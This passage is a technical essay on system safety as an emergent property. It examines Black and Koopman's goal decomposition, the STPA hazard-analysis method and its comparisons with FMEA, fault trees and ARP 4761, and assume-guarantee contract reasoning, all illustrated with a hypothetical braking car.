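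### Splitting a safety goal among components

*System safety as an emergent property in composite systems* (Black and Koopman, 2009) examines how far engineers can divide an emergent safety goal among components. It builds on a method from *Indirect Control Path Analysis and Goal Coverage Strategies* (Black and Koopman, 2008), intended especially for projects where separate teams develop the parts. The analyst starts with a safety goal for the whole system and identifies which components affect it and how. In the braking car, the distance to the obstacle depends on the speed, which depends on the brakes, which respond to the actuators, which follow the planner, which relies on the camera module. The analyst then breaks the goal into subgoals along these paths, using a strategy for covering the whole goal. Black and Koopman tried the method on a distributed elevator and a semi-autonomous car.

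The 2009 paper adds mathematical definitions of composable and emergent behaviour, and identifies special cases in which engineers can partly decompose an emergent goal. As Rushby summarises the idea, engineers look for local goals G1 to Gn that together are equivalent to the system goal G, and allow for an unknown extra element X:

G ⇔ G1 ∧ G2 ∧ … ∧ Gn ∧ X

Here ∧ means "and", and ⇔ means that each side is true exactly when the other is. The aim is to make X as small as possible.

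For the braking car, G is that the car stops before the obstacle. The local goals are the specifications of the camera module, the planner and actuators, and the brakes. They do not imply G by themselves, and the missing X is the speed limit of 22 m/s. Together, the local goals and X guarantee G, but they are not equivalent to it, because G can hold even when a local goal is not met. At 10 m/s, for example, the car needs only about 15 m to stop, so it would be safe even if the camera module failed to meet its specification and detected the obstacle at 30 m.

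Black and Koopman then derived goals for the key subsystems of the semi-autonomous car and monitored both these and the system goals while the vehicle ran. The subsystem monitors produced false negatives, in which the car violated a system goal but no subsystem monitor detected a violation. Meeting the subgoals therefore did not guarantee meeting the original goal. The imaginary car at 30 m/s would also produce a false negative, because every component is within its specification. But the subsystem monitors detected some violations of system goals, and monitoring at both levels revealed safety-related errors that human testers might not have noticed.

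Partial decomposition was therefore useful, but it left a remainder. Results from one vehicle cannot show how large the remainder usually is, or whether a better analysis would have removed it. Rushby thinks the scheme takes too simple a view of how local goals combine when components interact. His criticism seems fair, because a list of goals joined by "and" does not record which component relies on which.

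Progress since then has been uneven. Koopman (2011), in *The Grand Challenge of Embedded System Dependability*, reported much progress on composing components predictably in real-time systems, but much left to do for safety. One worry was that a city full of smart thermostats might collectively take down the power grid. Gleirscher and Kugele (2019), in *Assurance of System Safety*, reviewed about two decades of applied research. They accept that, given a decomposition of the system, engineers can restate safety as a combination of component properties, but they found a lack of research on how to do this.

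### An analyst who knows everything

If an ideal analyst could derive every hazard from complete descriptions of the parts, their connections and the surroundings, safety would still be emergent in some senses of the word but not in others.

| Sense of "emergent" | Does it fit the braking car? | Does it survive the ideal analyst? |
|---|---|---|
| The parts do not have the property themselves | Yes | Yes |
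| Only a simulation reveals it | No, a formula is enough | Yes, in systems where it applies |
| It surprises the designers | Only if they overlooked something | No |
| Nobody could derive it, even in principle | No | No, the supposition excludes it |

The weak conclusion needs only the sense in the top row. No component has a stopping distance, so even with proofs about the components, someone must still account for the speed and the arrangement of the parts. Emergence in the sense of surprise supports a practical warning that this further argument may leave something out, so engineers should search for hazards deliberately. Weak emergence would mean that analysts sometimes have to run a model of the whole system, but they build that model from descriptions of the parts and their connections, so they are still reasoning from the parts.

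Only the sense in the bottom row would support the strong conclusion in its interesting form. It resembles what philosophers call strong emergence, in which the whole has causal powers that do not come from its parts. Bedau considers this logically possible but "uncomfortably like magic", and notes that its defenders kept citing the same papers on embryonic cells and consciousness, most of them then about 25 years old. None of the accidents Leveson describes requires strong emergence to explain it.

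A defender of the strong conclusion could reject the supposition that we have complete descriptions, because nobody ever does. This is plainly true for self-driving cars. *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?* (Koopman, 2025) describes their environments as changing and incompletely defined, with unexpected obstacles and types of vehicle. But then the problem is missing knowledge, as Rushby says, which also hampers an analysis of the whole system.

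## Safety as a control problem: STAMP and STPA

Engineers who accept that component proofs need a further argument about the whole system must still work out what that argument has to cover. STPA is meant to find gaps, such as the braking car's missing speed limit, in advance. It is based on STAMP's account of how control becomes inadequate.

### Constraints, controllers and process models

A safety constraint is a condition that the system must satisfy to prevent a hazard. Leveson and Thomas obtain constraints by inverting hazards. If the hazard is that aircraft come too close to each other, the constraint is that they must stay a minimum distance apart. In STAMP, an accident happens because nothing adequately enforced such a constraint. A component failure can be the reason, so the older model of an accident as a chain of failures is a special case.

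Controllers enforce the constraints. Each one sends commands to a process below it and receives feedback about the result. If every airline chose its own times and routes, too many aircraft might try to land at Heathrow at 5 pm, so air traffic control directs the crews. Each crew directs its aircraft's automation, which operates the brakes and engines. Leveson and Thomas use "control" broadly, to include interlocks, maintenance procedures, regulation, insurance and a company's culture. A command in their diagrams means only that the controller has a way to send it, and the recipient may not follow it.

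A controller acts on a process model, its internal picture of whatever it controls, and that model can be wrong even when nothing has broken. A car rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. Cars parked on a ferry move with their engines off, so the devices disabled them, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. In STAMP's terms, the device's process model was wrong because it counted any movement with the engine off as theft.

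Feedback keeps the process model up to date. At the University of Graz, pilots often broke the pedals of a flight simulator, although the same pedals do not break in the certified aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop. The simulator did not reproduce this movement, so the pilots braked harder and longer than necessary. Correcting the software was a better remedy than fitting stronger pedals.

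Leveson and Thomas identify causes of inadequate control around this loop. The controller may break down or lose power. Its decision rule may be wrong from the start, or become wrong as the system changes. Another controller may give it a bad instruction. Its process model may be wrong because feedback is missing, late, false or misread. Even a good command may not reach the process, or the process may respond unexpectedly.

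### The four steps on the braking car

STPA begins by identifying losses and hazards. For the braking car, the losses are death or injury, and damage to the car or other property. One hazard, H-1, is that the car does not keep a safe distance from an obstacle ahead. Another, H-2, is that it brakes hard when nothing ahead requires it, which endangers anyone following closely. Leveson and Thomas recommend listing at most seven to ten hazards. Analysts then invert each hazard into a constraint. They may also add constraints for when prevention fails, for example that a car already too close must slow down as much as it can before any impact.

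The analysts then draw the control structure. The driver is at the top, with the pedals, the steering wheel and a switch for automatic braking. The planner is below the driver and commands the actuators and brakes, and the car's motion is at the bottom. The planner receives the obstacle's position from the camera module and the car's speed from sensors on the wheels. The driver watches the road, hears warnings and feels the car slow down. The diagram shows that two controllers share the brakes, since the driver can also apply them directly, so the analysts have to consider what happens when their commands conflict.

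Leveson and Thomas say that systems theory treats a system as a whole, but STPA's control structure diagram consists of components and their connections, so analysts who use it also reason from the parts. The diagram also usually omits physical interactions, such as those between parts that sit close together or the spread of a fire, so an analyst could easily overlook a steering motor that draws current away from the brake actuators.

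In the third step, the analysts look for situations in which each command would lead to a hazard. Unsafe control actions fall into four types, which Leveson and Thomas apply to people in the same way as to machines.

| Type | The planner's command to brake | The driver's command to switch automatic braking off |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The planner does not command braking when the car is doing 22 m/s and a stopped van is 60 m ahead (H-1) | The driver leaves the system on when it keeps braking for obstacles that do not exist (H-2) |
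| Given | The planner commands full braking when the lane is clear and a lorry is close behind (H-2) | The driver switches off a working system and then looks away from the road (H-1) |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | The planner commands braking so late that full braking begins 0.9 s after detection at 60 m (H-1) | The driver switches the system off during an automatic stop, before the car has stopped (H-1) |
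| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The planner releases the brakes while the car is still approaching the van (H-1) | Not applicable, because switching off has no duration |

The 0.9 s figure comes from the car's stopping distance. At 22 m/s the design has about 4 m to spare, which the car covers in 0.2 s, so if full braking starts after 0.9 s instead of 0.7 s, the car uses up the whole margin.

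Every entry needs a context, because no engineer would include a command that was always unsafe. The context has to describe the actual state of the road and the car, not the controller's model of it, which may be wrong. Because STPA is a worst-case analysis, analysts disregard existing safeguards at this stage and record a missing braking command even though an alert driver might brake in time. Inverting each entry gives a constraint on one controller, such as "the planner must not release the brakes while the car is still approaching an obstacle". Engineers can translate many such constraints into logic.

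The last step is to explain how each unsafe control action could occur and how a safe command could fail to take effect. Some of these loss scenarios involve ordinary failures, such as a broken actuator or a wiring error that stops the command from reaching the actuator.

Others involve no failure at all. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes a collision avoidance system that warns the driver and brakes automatically if the driver does not respond. A driver who presses the brake during automatic braking can increase the pressure, but this also deactivates the system for the rest of that encounter. Suppose the imaginary car's specification contains the same rule. The planner detects a stopped van at 60 m and starts to brake. The startled driver presses the pedal lightly, expecting the car to keep braking, and the planner stops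 braking, as specified. The driver's pressure alone slows the car at only 2 m/s². Even if the car slowed at that rate over the full 60 m, it would hit the van at about 15.6 m/s, or 56 km/h.

The camera module, planner, actuators and brakes have all met their specifications. The scenario shows how the planner could still stop braking too soon, and suggests applying the stronger of the two braking requests as a remedy.

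Leveson and Thomas give an example from aircraft brakes in which the process model is wrong. While an anti-skid system is working, the measured wheel speed can momentarily fall to zero although the aircraft is still moving. The automatic brake controller then registers the aircraft as stopped and does not brake, even though the sensor measured the wheel speed correctly.

### Comparisons with older methods

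Leveson and Thomas claim that in all the many evaluations comparing STPA with older methods, STPA found every causal scenario the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They refer readers to presentations at MIT's own workshops for some of these evaluations.

The usual alternatives to STPA are failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault tree analysis. In FMEA, the analyst lists the ways each component could fail and traces the effects up to the whole system. In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts from an unwanted event and works down through the combinations of events that could produce it.

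Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, tested the three methods with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, randomly divided into three groups of seven. Each group used every method once, each time on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft's collision avoidance system. The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours for each analysis, and each group handed in a joint list of software safety requirements.

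| Method | Mean share of requirements ("recall") | Median share of requirement types | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 0.443 | 0.70 | 116 min |
| FMEA | 0.326 | 0.60 | 94 min |
| Fault trees | 0.231 | 0.30 | 88 min |

The differences in recall and the extra time for STPA were statistically significant. The students rated the three methods as about equally easy to understand and use.

"Recall" here means each method's share of the requirements that the students reported with any method, rather than the usual share of what there is to find. The three averages add up to exactly 1, which suggests that the researchers counted a requirement again whenever a second group reported it. If so, the score measures the relative length of the lists and cannot show whether the STPA groups found everything the others did. The classification into types also came partly from Leveson's own scheme of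 control flaws, which may have favoured STPA.

Still, the STPA groups recorded about 36% more requirements than the FMEA groups in about 23% more time, so the extra time alone does not obviously explain the difference. The STPA groups also used nearly all of the two hours and might have found more requirements with more time. The experiment is modest evidence that beginners produce more requirements with STPA, but it rests on only three group reports for each method. It does not support the claim about lower cost.

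Sulaman and colleagues tested the claim more directly. One of them had already applied STPA to the collision avoidance system, and another, who had 20 years of industrial experience, applied FMEA to it without looking at the STPA results. The comparison was a desk study of a design taken from patents and published papers.

The FMEA analyst found 21 hazards and the STPA analyst 22, in roughly the same time. Together they found 30 distinct hazards. Thirteen of the FMEA hazards matched STPA hazards, and the other eight did not. The paper's text puts the number unique to STPA at nine, but its list of matches gives 11, because two broad STPA hazards each matched two narrower FMEA hazards. The STPA analyst described causes in more detail, particularly delayed or missing signals. Sulaman and colleagues concluded that neither method was sufficient and that the two complemented each other.

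The STPA list omits eight hazards, which contradicts the claim that STPA always finds everything the older methods do. A defender could reply that many of the listed "hazards" are causes by Leveson and Thomas's definition, and that a better analyst would have found the missing ones. Both points are fair, but the second changes the claim from what happened in all evaluations to what an ideal analyst would achieve.

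Neither analyst found a hazard involving human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that the system may not involve much human input, but the driver can override it, and the override rule produced the collision with the van described above. The STPA analyst examined the signal that resets the system when the driver brakes, but rated the resulting hazard as negligible.

The most debated comparison was between STPA and ARP 4761, the aircraft industry's guidance on safety assessment. In 2014 Leveson's group at MIT used STPA to reanalyse the standard's worked example, an aircraft's wheel brakes. The group reported hazards that the original analysis had omitted, particularly ones involving software, human factors and operations. Fleming, Thomas and Leveson (2015), in *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes*, argued that the ARP 4761 process had limited effectiveness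 for modern, complex aircraft.

In *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, posted to the System Safety mailing list, Squair (2014) objected that the group had compared STPA with a worked example whose problems other researchers had described in 1999. A weak example does not show what a skilled team could achieve under the same standard. But Squair agreed that the standard concentrates on failures, and quoted its instruction to identify each failure condition. Even an analyst who followed that instruction well would be looking for the wrong thing in the ferry case.

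Ladkin (2014), in a reply also titled *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, defended redoing a worked example as a standard way to compare methods, but was wary of generalising from it. He argued that if so many papers show the traditional methods missing something, the methods probably do miss things, even though people often dismiss such papers because any doctoral student can improve a technique on one chosen example. Real cases support this, such as a 2005 flight from Perth in which a Boeing 777 pitched up and down without pilot command because of a software error that the usual analyses had not revealed.

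Ladkin thought engineers could do much better by adding reliable checks to the methods they already know, and he did not conclude that everyone should adopt STPA. The MIT report was more cautious than the later handbook, calling STPA "one possibility" and encouraging work on other approaches.

Aviation regulators have since tried the method themselves. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) reports on a US Federal Aviation Administration project with about 20 experts from American, European and Brazilian authorities, the International Civil Aviation Organization and NASA. The experts applied STPA to real systems that had already undergone standard assessments, and saw only afterwards which flaws had come to light in service. They found real flaws that independent teams using existing methods had missed.

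Checking the results against flaws that actually occurred is a much better test than counting entries in a list. But the test favoured STPA if the organisers chose systems in which the standard methods were already known to have missed flaws. The published conclusions come from surveys of the participants, and Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook. Most participants also believed that STPA would have caught the 737 MAX's problems more reliably than current practice, though that is easier to conclude after the accidents.

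These studies make a reasonable case that STPA adds something to component-based methods, especially where software and people interact, but they do not show that it can replace those methods. In *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems*, a Finnish review for the nuclear industry, Teikari (2014) found the early experience with STPA very positive but wanted more from independent users. That request still seems justified.

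### What STPA leaves to the analyst

Thomas and Van Houdt say that an STPA team typically needs a qualified facilitator, and that becoming one generally takes years of experience on large projects. Every method of hazard analysis depends on skill, but this dependence makes STPA hard to test, because its supporters can always blame a poor result on the team.

Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action "provably complete" because a controller either gives a command or does not, and a command that it gives can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. However, having a complete set of types does not ensure that an analyst will consider every context in which a command could be unsafe. An analyst who never thinks of a lorry close behind the car can fill in every row of the table and still overlook the danger of braking when the road ahead is clear.

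STPA has some internal checks. For example, if an unsafe control action leads to none of the listed hazards, the list may be incomplete. But these checks cannot reveal a context that nobody considered. Ladkin recalls that in 2010 Jackson reanalysed an example from Leveson's book with Alloy, a tool for checking logical models, and found things that the STPA analysis had missed. A member of Ladkin's group then used another method and found things that Jackson seemed to have missed.

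STPA deliberately leaves out probabilities. Suppose that either of two pumps can supply enough water and that each can fail in four ways. A fault tree gives 16 pairs of failures that stop the supply. If the failures are independent and their probabilities are known, an engineer can calculate how likely each pair is. Leveson and Thomas argue that software and people do not fail at random. They also cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two of these batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

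FMEA's usual scores are a poor substitute. In the study by Sulaman and colleagues, the analyst rated severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 5 and multiplied the ratings. A failure to switch to manual braking scored 5 × 4 × 4 = 80. An attacker who imitates a sensor scored only 5 × 1 × 3 = 15, a result the researchers considered misleading.

Unreliable probabilities call for caution, but designers sometimes need numbers. If the braking car reacts to fainter signs of an obstacle, it will miss fewer vans but brake more often for nothing. STPA identifies both dangers, but to set the threshold, the designers also need to know how often each mistake would occur and how much harm it would do. Stirrup, a safety engineer at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, similarly complains in *System Theoretic Process Analysis* (2016) that STPA's results do not lend themselves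 to an evaluation of risk. Stirrup considers STPA excellent for examining interfaces but prefers to use it after a traditional analysis has defined the controls and the risk.

STPA can produce so many results that they are hard to manage. A system with 100 commands, three dangerous contexts for each of the four types of unsafe control action, and five causes for each context would give 6,000 scenarios, many of which might need their own requirement. Even for the small collision avoidance system, Sulaman and colleagues found it hard to search for causes because there were so many. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with an abstract diagram and adding detail later, and analysts can stop refining a cause once they have an effective remedy for it. This keeps the work manageable, but analysts have to judge where to stop.

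A limited analysis can still be useful. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* describes a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

### STPA for AI systems

The same paper argues that AI companies need to look for hazards more systematically. In 2025 their published safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but described no structured method of hazard analysis in detail. The paper demonstrates one such method, STPA, on a company whose AI agent helps with research and has access to confidential code.

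The four types of unsafe control action apply easily here. A team's command to shut the agent down is unsafe if the team does not give it during a leak of the code, gives it when there is no leak, gives it too late, or keeps the agent shut down for too long. STPA's first step, which identifies hazards, fits less neatly. The analysis takes 18 hazards from an existing threat model, and the printed examples all name the agent, although Leveson and Thomas advise against hazards that refer to a single component. Starting from such hazards may lead analysts to overlook a leak through another part of the company. The paper demonstrates that STPA is usable for such systems, but without a comparison group it does not show how much STPA adds.

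Learned components make the last step harder. An analyst can write down unsafe commands for the braking car without looking inside the camera module's neural network, but may find no readable rule or process model to explain why the network missed a van. This is partly why *RL-STPA* reinterprets the steps for learned controllers. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* considers the danger that people lose control of very capable AI systems. For that danger, there are also few past accidents to check an analysis against.

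Language models could also do more of the analysis, which the 2025 paper on frontier AI presents as a way to reduce the burden on human experts. A program can easily confirm that every command has an entry for all four types and that every entry leads to a listed hazard. These checks would catch clerical gaps in a very long analysis, but not a command missing from the diagram or a context that the model omitted and its reviewers overlooked.

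Even a thorough analysis produces constraints without showing that the finished system satisfies them. The MIT report on ARP 4761 therefore kept the existing verification of aircraft software and electronics as a necessary later stage. For the braking car, STPA can produce the requirement that the planner must not release the brakes too soon, but engineers still have to show that the planner, the actuators and the driver's override together never violate it.

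## What assume-guarantee contracts can prove about interactions

The constraint that the planner must not release the brakes too soon involves the planner, the actuators and the driver. Engineers can check it by model checking, in which they build a single model of the whole car and a program explores every state the model can reach. But the model can be too large to explore. For example, ten components with 100 states each can have up to 10²⁰ combined states. *Learning to divide and conquer* (Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, 2008) avoids the combined model by checking each component separately, under an assumption about the others. We need exact definitions to see when separate checks amount to a proof about the whole car.

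### Traces and the logician's "safety"

A trace is a record of one run of a system. For the braking car, it might list the speed, the distance to the obstacle, the camera module's report and the braking force at every moment of one trip. A trace property is a condition that each trace meets or violates on its own, such as "the car never touches the obstacle". "The average trip takes 20 minutes" is not a trace property, because it depends on the lengths of all the trips.

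*Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023) treats both properties and components as sets of traces. A property P is the set of traces that meet a given condition. A component M is the set of traces it can take part in, and it satisfies P if all of them belong to P, written M ⊆ P. The camera module alone allows any braking force, and the brakes alone allow any camera report. Connecting two components leaves only the traces that both allow, so the combination M1 ∥ M2 is the intersection M1 ∩ M2.

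Logicians give "safety property" a technical meaning. Informally, it requires that nothing bad ever happens in a run. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010), in *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods*, give the exact condition that a trace meets the property if every finite beginning of it can be continued into a trace that does. Any violation therefore occurs by some definite moment, and nothing later can repair it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, so no finite part of a run can violate it.

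Neither safety properties nor liveness properties correspond exactly to safety in the sense of avoiding losses. "The dashboard clock never shows 25:00" is a safety property, even though violating it would not kill anyone. "After a crash, the car eventually calls for help" is a liveness property whose violation could lead to a death. Adding a ten-second deadline turns it into a safety property, because the requirement is violated once ten seconds pass without a call. A car that never leaves the garage satisfies "never touches the obstacle", so designers usually add a liveness property that requires it to move.

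### Contracts and the basic rule

A contract is a pair of properties (A, G), where A is the assumption and G is the guarantee. In the definition used by Incer and colleagues, a component implements the contract if it satisfies G in every environment that satisfies A. If the environment violates A, the component may do anything. They make this explicit by enlarging G to include every trace that violates A.

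One contract refines another if it accepts every environment the other accepts and guarantees at least as much. In symbols, (A, G) refines (A′, G′) if A′ ⊆ A and G ⊆ G′. For example, a contract for a camera module that detects obstacles at 70 m in rain or sunshine refines one that requires detection at 60 m in sunshine. The supplier can therefore substitute the 70 m camera without asking the carmaker to redo the proof.

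Composing two contracts gives a contract for the connected components:

G = G1 ∩ G2

A = (A1 ∩ A2) ∪ ¬(G1 ∩ G2)

The combined guarantee is both guarantees together. The combined assumption is weaker than A1 and A2 together, because one component can meet an assumption of the other. The planner assumes that a report arrives in time, and the camera module provides it, so the road and the driver do not have to. The second term, in which ¬ means "not", weakens the assumption by allowing traces that components that meet their contracts would never produce, so the surroundings need not prevent them.

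The basic rule for proving a property P of two components has two premises:

1. M1 satisfies P in any environment that satisfies A.
2. M2 satisfies A.

It follows that M1 ∥ M2 satisfies P, because any trace of the combined system is a trace of M2 and so belongs to A by the second premise. It is also a trace of M1, and by the first premise every trace of M1 that belongs to A belongs to P. Circular versions of the rule, in which each component relies on the other's guarantee, need extra conditions to prevent the two guarantees from being used to justify each other when neither holds.

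### The braking car, proved from its parts

The contracts for the braking car might look like this:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Camera module | A stationary obstacle is in the lane and in clear view | It reports the obstacle at 60 m or more |
| Planner and actuators | The report arrives at 60 m or more, and the driver touches neither pedal | Full braking starts within 0.7 s of the report and lasts until the car stops |
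| Brakes | The road is dry | Full braking slows the car by at least 6 m/s² |

The contract for the whole car also assumes that its speed is at most 22 m/s until full braking starts. From that speed, the car's stopping distance is at most 15.4 m + 40.3 m = 55.7 m, so it stops at least 4.3 m short of an obstacle reported at 60 m.

The three local guarantees and the assumptions together imply "no collision", which is not a property of any single component. In the basic rule, M2 is the camera module, A is "the report arrives at 60 m or more", and M1 is the rest of the car. The stopping distance establishes the first premise, and the camera module's contract establishes the second.

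Writing out the contracts also exposes a gap. The original specification required full braking within 0.7 s but did not require the car to keep braking, and the calculation fails without that requirement. This gap allows STPA's startled-driver scenario, in which a light touch on the brake pedal cancels automatic braking. The contract excludes the scenario by assuming that the driver touches neither pedal, which is optimistic for a startled driver. If the designers instead make the car apply the stronger of the two braking requests, the planner no longer needs the assumption about the brake pedal. The proof does not settle which option to choose, but the designers cannot complete it without dealing with the case.

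The same calculation shows that the rest of the car only needs the camera module to report at more than 55.7 m. Păsăreanu and colleagues call such a condition the weakest assumption, meaning that the combined system satisfies the property if and only if the other component meets it. A cheaper camera with a range of 57 m would break its present contract, but the car would still stop in time.

Assume-guarantee reasoning also applies to physical systems. In *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for Dynamical Systems*, Sharf, Besselink and colleagues (2020) define contracts for systems that follow linear equations from one time step to the next. They prove that if two systems each satisfy their contracts and one feeds into the other, the chain satisfies the composition of the two contracts. They also verify a safety requirement for two autonomous vehicles. The contracts specify only inputs and outputs,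 so engineers can analyse a design before they know how a sensor will work internally.

### A mismatch found by composition

Composing contracts can also reveal an interaction problem that nobody wrote down. Pacti, an open-source tool that Incer and others described in 2025, computes the contract of a connected system, but at first it handled only formulas without a notion of time. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* extends Pacti to GR(1), a restricted logical language for stating what holds at the start, what always holds and what recurs forever.

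In its braking example, a supervisor issues speed commands and a vehicle carries them out. The traffic condition is "urgent" when the obstacle is within 10 m, "warning" from 10 to 15 m, and "clear" beyond that. In clear conditions, the supervisor may command any speed, in metres per second, from a tenth to a fifth of the distance in metres. The vehicle's contract assumes that a command to keep moving is never below 2 m/s. At 16 m, however, the supervisor's contract allows a command of 1.6 m/s, which violates that assumption.

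Pacti found the mismatch automatically and added the weakest condition that removes it, which is that the obstacle is at least 20 m away whenever conditions are clear. Neither component's contract contained that condition. This is the kind of interaction that Leveson warns about, and the tool derived it from descriptions of the parts. Pacti computed the contract of the whole system and a specification for a replacement supervisor in about a second.

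But the new condition places a requirement on the road. Because everything beyond 15 m counts as clear, the condition rules out every distance between 15 and 20 m, and a car approaching a parked van has to pass through that range. The car cannot skip the range between two time steps, because from 20 m or more the contracts let it advance by at most a fifth of the distance plus half a metre, which leaves it at least 15.5 m away. The composed contract therefore does not cover an ordinary approach to a parked van. The paper reuses the condition as an assumption of its safety target, so the proof that supervisor and vehicle meet the target has the same restriction. Most of the numbers in the example are illustrative, and a real project could change the supervisor's commands. But somebody would have to notice that the computed assumption is unrealistic, because the tool checks only whether the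 contracts fit together.

### Why a sufficient assumption always exists

The interesting form of Leveson's strong conclusion was that some behaviour of the whole cannot be derived even from complete facts about the parts and their connections. This is provably false for a large class of cases. Suppose that a model is closed, meaning that it includes everything that influences the system, and that M1 ∥ M2 satisfies some trace property P. Then the basic rule always works for some assumption A, because we can choose M2 itself as A. The first premise is then that M1 ∥ M2 satisfies P, which we have supposed, and the second is that M2 satisfies M2, which is trivially true.

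A rule is complete if it can prove everything that is true. Namjoshi and Trefler extend the argument to any number of components, and admit that the rule is "in some sense, trivially complete". Using M2 as its own assumption saves no work, because it means checking the whole system. They also prove a more informative result about a circular rule of their own, which is that the extra statements a proof needs only have to mention the variables a component shares with other components, not its internal workings. If the components share few variables, those statements may be short.

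A defender of Leveson could object that the theorem assumes its conclusion, because defining composition as intersection already rules out any behavior of the whole that its parts do not allow. That is true, but the definition is reasonable for a closed model. If the steering motor can slow the brake actuators, a closed model includes the electrical supply they share, and the intersection then takes account of it. The objection therefore depends on whether engineers can build such a model, which the theorem does not address.

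The theorem also leaves open whether a project's contracts are strong enough to prove the property. M2's complete behaviour always suffices as an assumption, but its written guarantee may not. If the camera module's supplier promises detection only at 50 m, nobody can prove from the contracts that the car stops in time, even if the camera always detects obstacles at 60 m. In this sense, a property can be emergent relative to one set of contracts and provable from a set with stronger guarantees.

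### Finding a useful assumption

An assumption saves work only if it is simpler than the component it stands for. Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998), in *You assume, we guarantee*, tried assume-guarantee reasoning on large verification problems and found that success depended critically on constructing suitable simplified stand-ins for the components.

Păsăreanu and colleagues automated the search for an assumption. Their program generates an assumption, tests both premises of the basic rule, and revises the assumption when a test fails. One of their examples is a communication channel with two components. Input accepts a message and sends it to Output, which delivers it and then returns an acknowledgement. The property to prove is that Input never accepts a second message before Output has delivered the first. The program's first assumption allowed an acknowledgement without a delivery,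 so Input could accept the next message too early. Its second assumption required a delivery before the acknowledgement. Input satisfies the property under that assumption, and Output satisfies the assumption, which completes the proof. For components with finitely many states, the search always ends with either a proof or a run that violates the property.

It is less clear how much effort assume-guarantee reasoning saves. In *Breaking up is hard to do*, Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke (2008) took a set of systems and tried every way of dividing each into two parts, using two verification tools. They then made the systems larger by adding copies of repeated tasks. The divided check could handle larger systems than a check of the whole in only a few cases, and even then the systems were only a few sizes larger. They called the results discouraging.

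Păsăreanu and colleagues, who included Cobleigh, reported in the same year that dividing the system could scale significantly better than checking it whole. The two findings are compatible. Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke tried every division, including ones no engineer would choose, though even the best divisions seldom helped much. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that the method works particularly well for well-structured systems with small interfaces. In one earlier case study, after someone picked out by hand the few interface actions that mattered, the divided check was orders of magnitude better than a check of the whole system. Neither paper reports how often real systems are so well structured.

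*Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Dardik and Kang, 2025) describes a method for finding inductive invariants, which are statements that hold at the start and that no step of the system can make false. An invariant for a whole system can be very large because it has to remain true after every step of every component. The method finds a smaller invariant for each component, and joining these with "and" gives an invariant for the whole system. Dardik and Kang used it to find an invariant for an industrial protocol that keeps copies of a MongoDB database consistent, which was beyond all existing automatic methods. However, they did so only semi-automatically, and their evidence comes from two case studies.

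For the GR(1) contracts, the running time depends mainly on how many internal variables the tool has to eliminate. In one family of test problems, it rose from 0.06 s with two variables to 27 s with six and more than ten minutes with eight. The check is also conservative, so one contract may refine another even when the tool fails to show it.

### Limits of circular rules and automatic decomposition

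Designers often reason circularly about components that exchange messages, because each component relies on the other to behave correctly. Under an unrestricted circular rule, if M1 guarantees P1 whenever P2 holds, and M2 guarantees P2 whenever P1 holds, then together they guarantee both. Maier gives a simple counterexample in *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete*, where the two components can do anything at all and P1 and P2 are the same property, P. Both premises are true because P holds whenever P holds, but nothing makes P hold.

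*Layering Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Hierarchical System Design* (Filippidis and Murray, 2018) gives an example of circular promises between two people. Alice promises to do *a* sometime after Bob does *b*, and Bob promises to do *b* sometime after Alice does *a*. If neither acts, both have kept their promises. For safety properties, the usual repair is to require each guarantee to hold one step longer than the assumption it rests on. Each component must then meet its guarantee at the first step without relying on the other, and the proof can proceed one step at a time.

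Such repairs make the rules sound, meaning that they never prove anything false, but they may leave true properties unprovable. Namjoshi and Trefler show this with two programs that juggle four tokens. Each program has a left and a right hand, and at every step each token moves to the next hand in a circle. All four hands start full, so both left hands stay full. One well-known circular rule cannot prove that the left hands stay full, because what the first program's left hand receives depends on the second program's right hand, which the property does not mention. Adding the claim that the right hands are full makes the proof easy, and Namjoshi and Trefler's complete circular rule allows such additions.

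In 2003 Maier proved that a circular rule cannot be both sound and complete if engineers can check its conditions one component at a time. "Complete" here means that the rule applies in every case where its premises and conclusion are true. This does not contradict Namjoshi and Trefler, who use "complete" in a different sense and let the prover add helpful statements. Maier points out that adding statements makes the components easier to check but the proof harder to find, because someone has to guess the right ones.

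A carmaker might want to write a requirement for the whole car and have a program work out what each component must do. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1990 that this problem is undecidable in general when components see different information, meaning that no algorithm can tell, for every overall requirement and every arrangement of components, whether suitable components exist. This limit does not apply to checking a finite system whose components are already given, as in the braking car.

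Filippidis and Murray avoid the problem by restricting the language to GR(1) and hiding a variable from a component only when the component can meet its requirements without that variable. They also show how easy it is to divide a requirement incorrectly by hand. In their example, visitors want to enter and leave a building whose doors open only if a visitor swipes a card and stands in front of a camera. Someone could plausibly write a contract that assumes a swipe is enough, but the security system does not guarantee that a door will open for a swipe alone.

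### Four ways a hazard can escape

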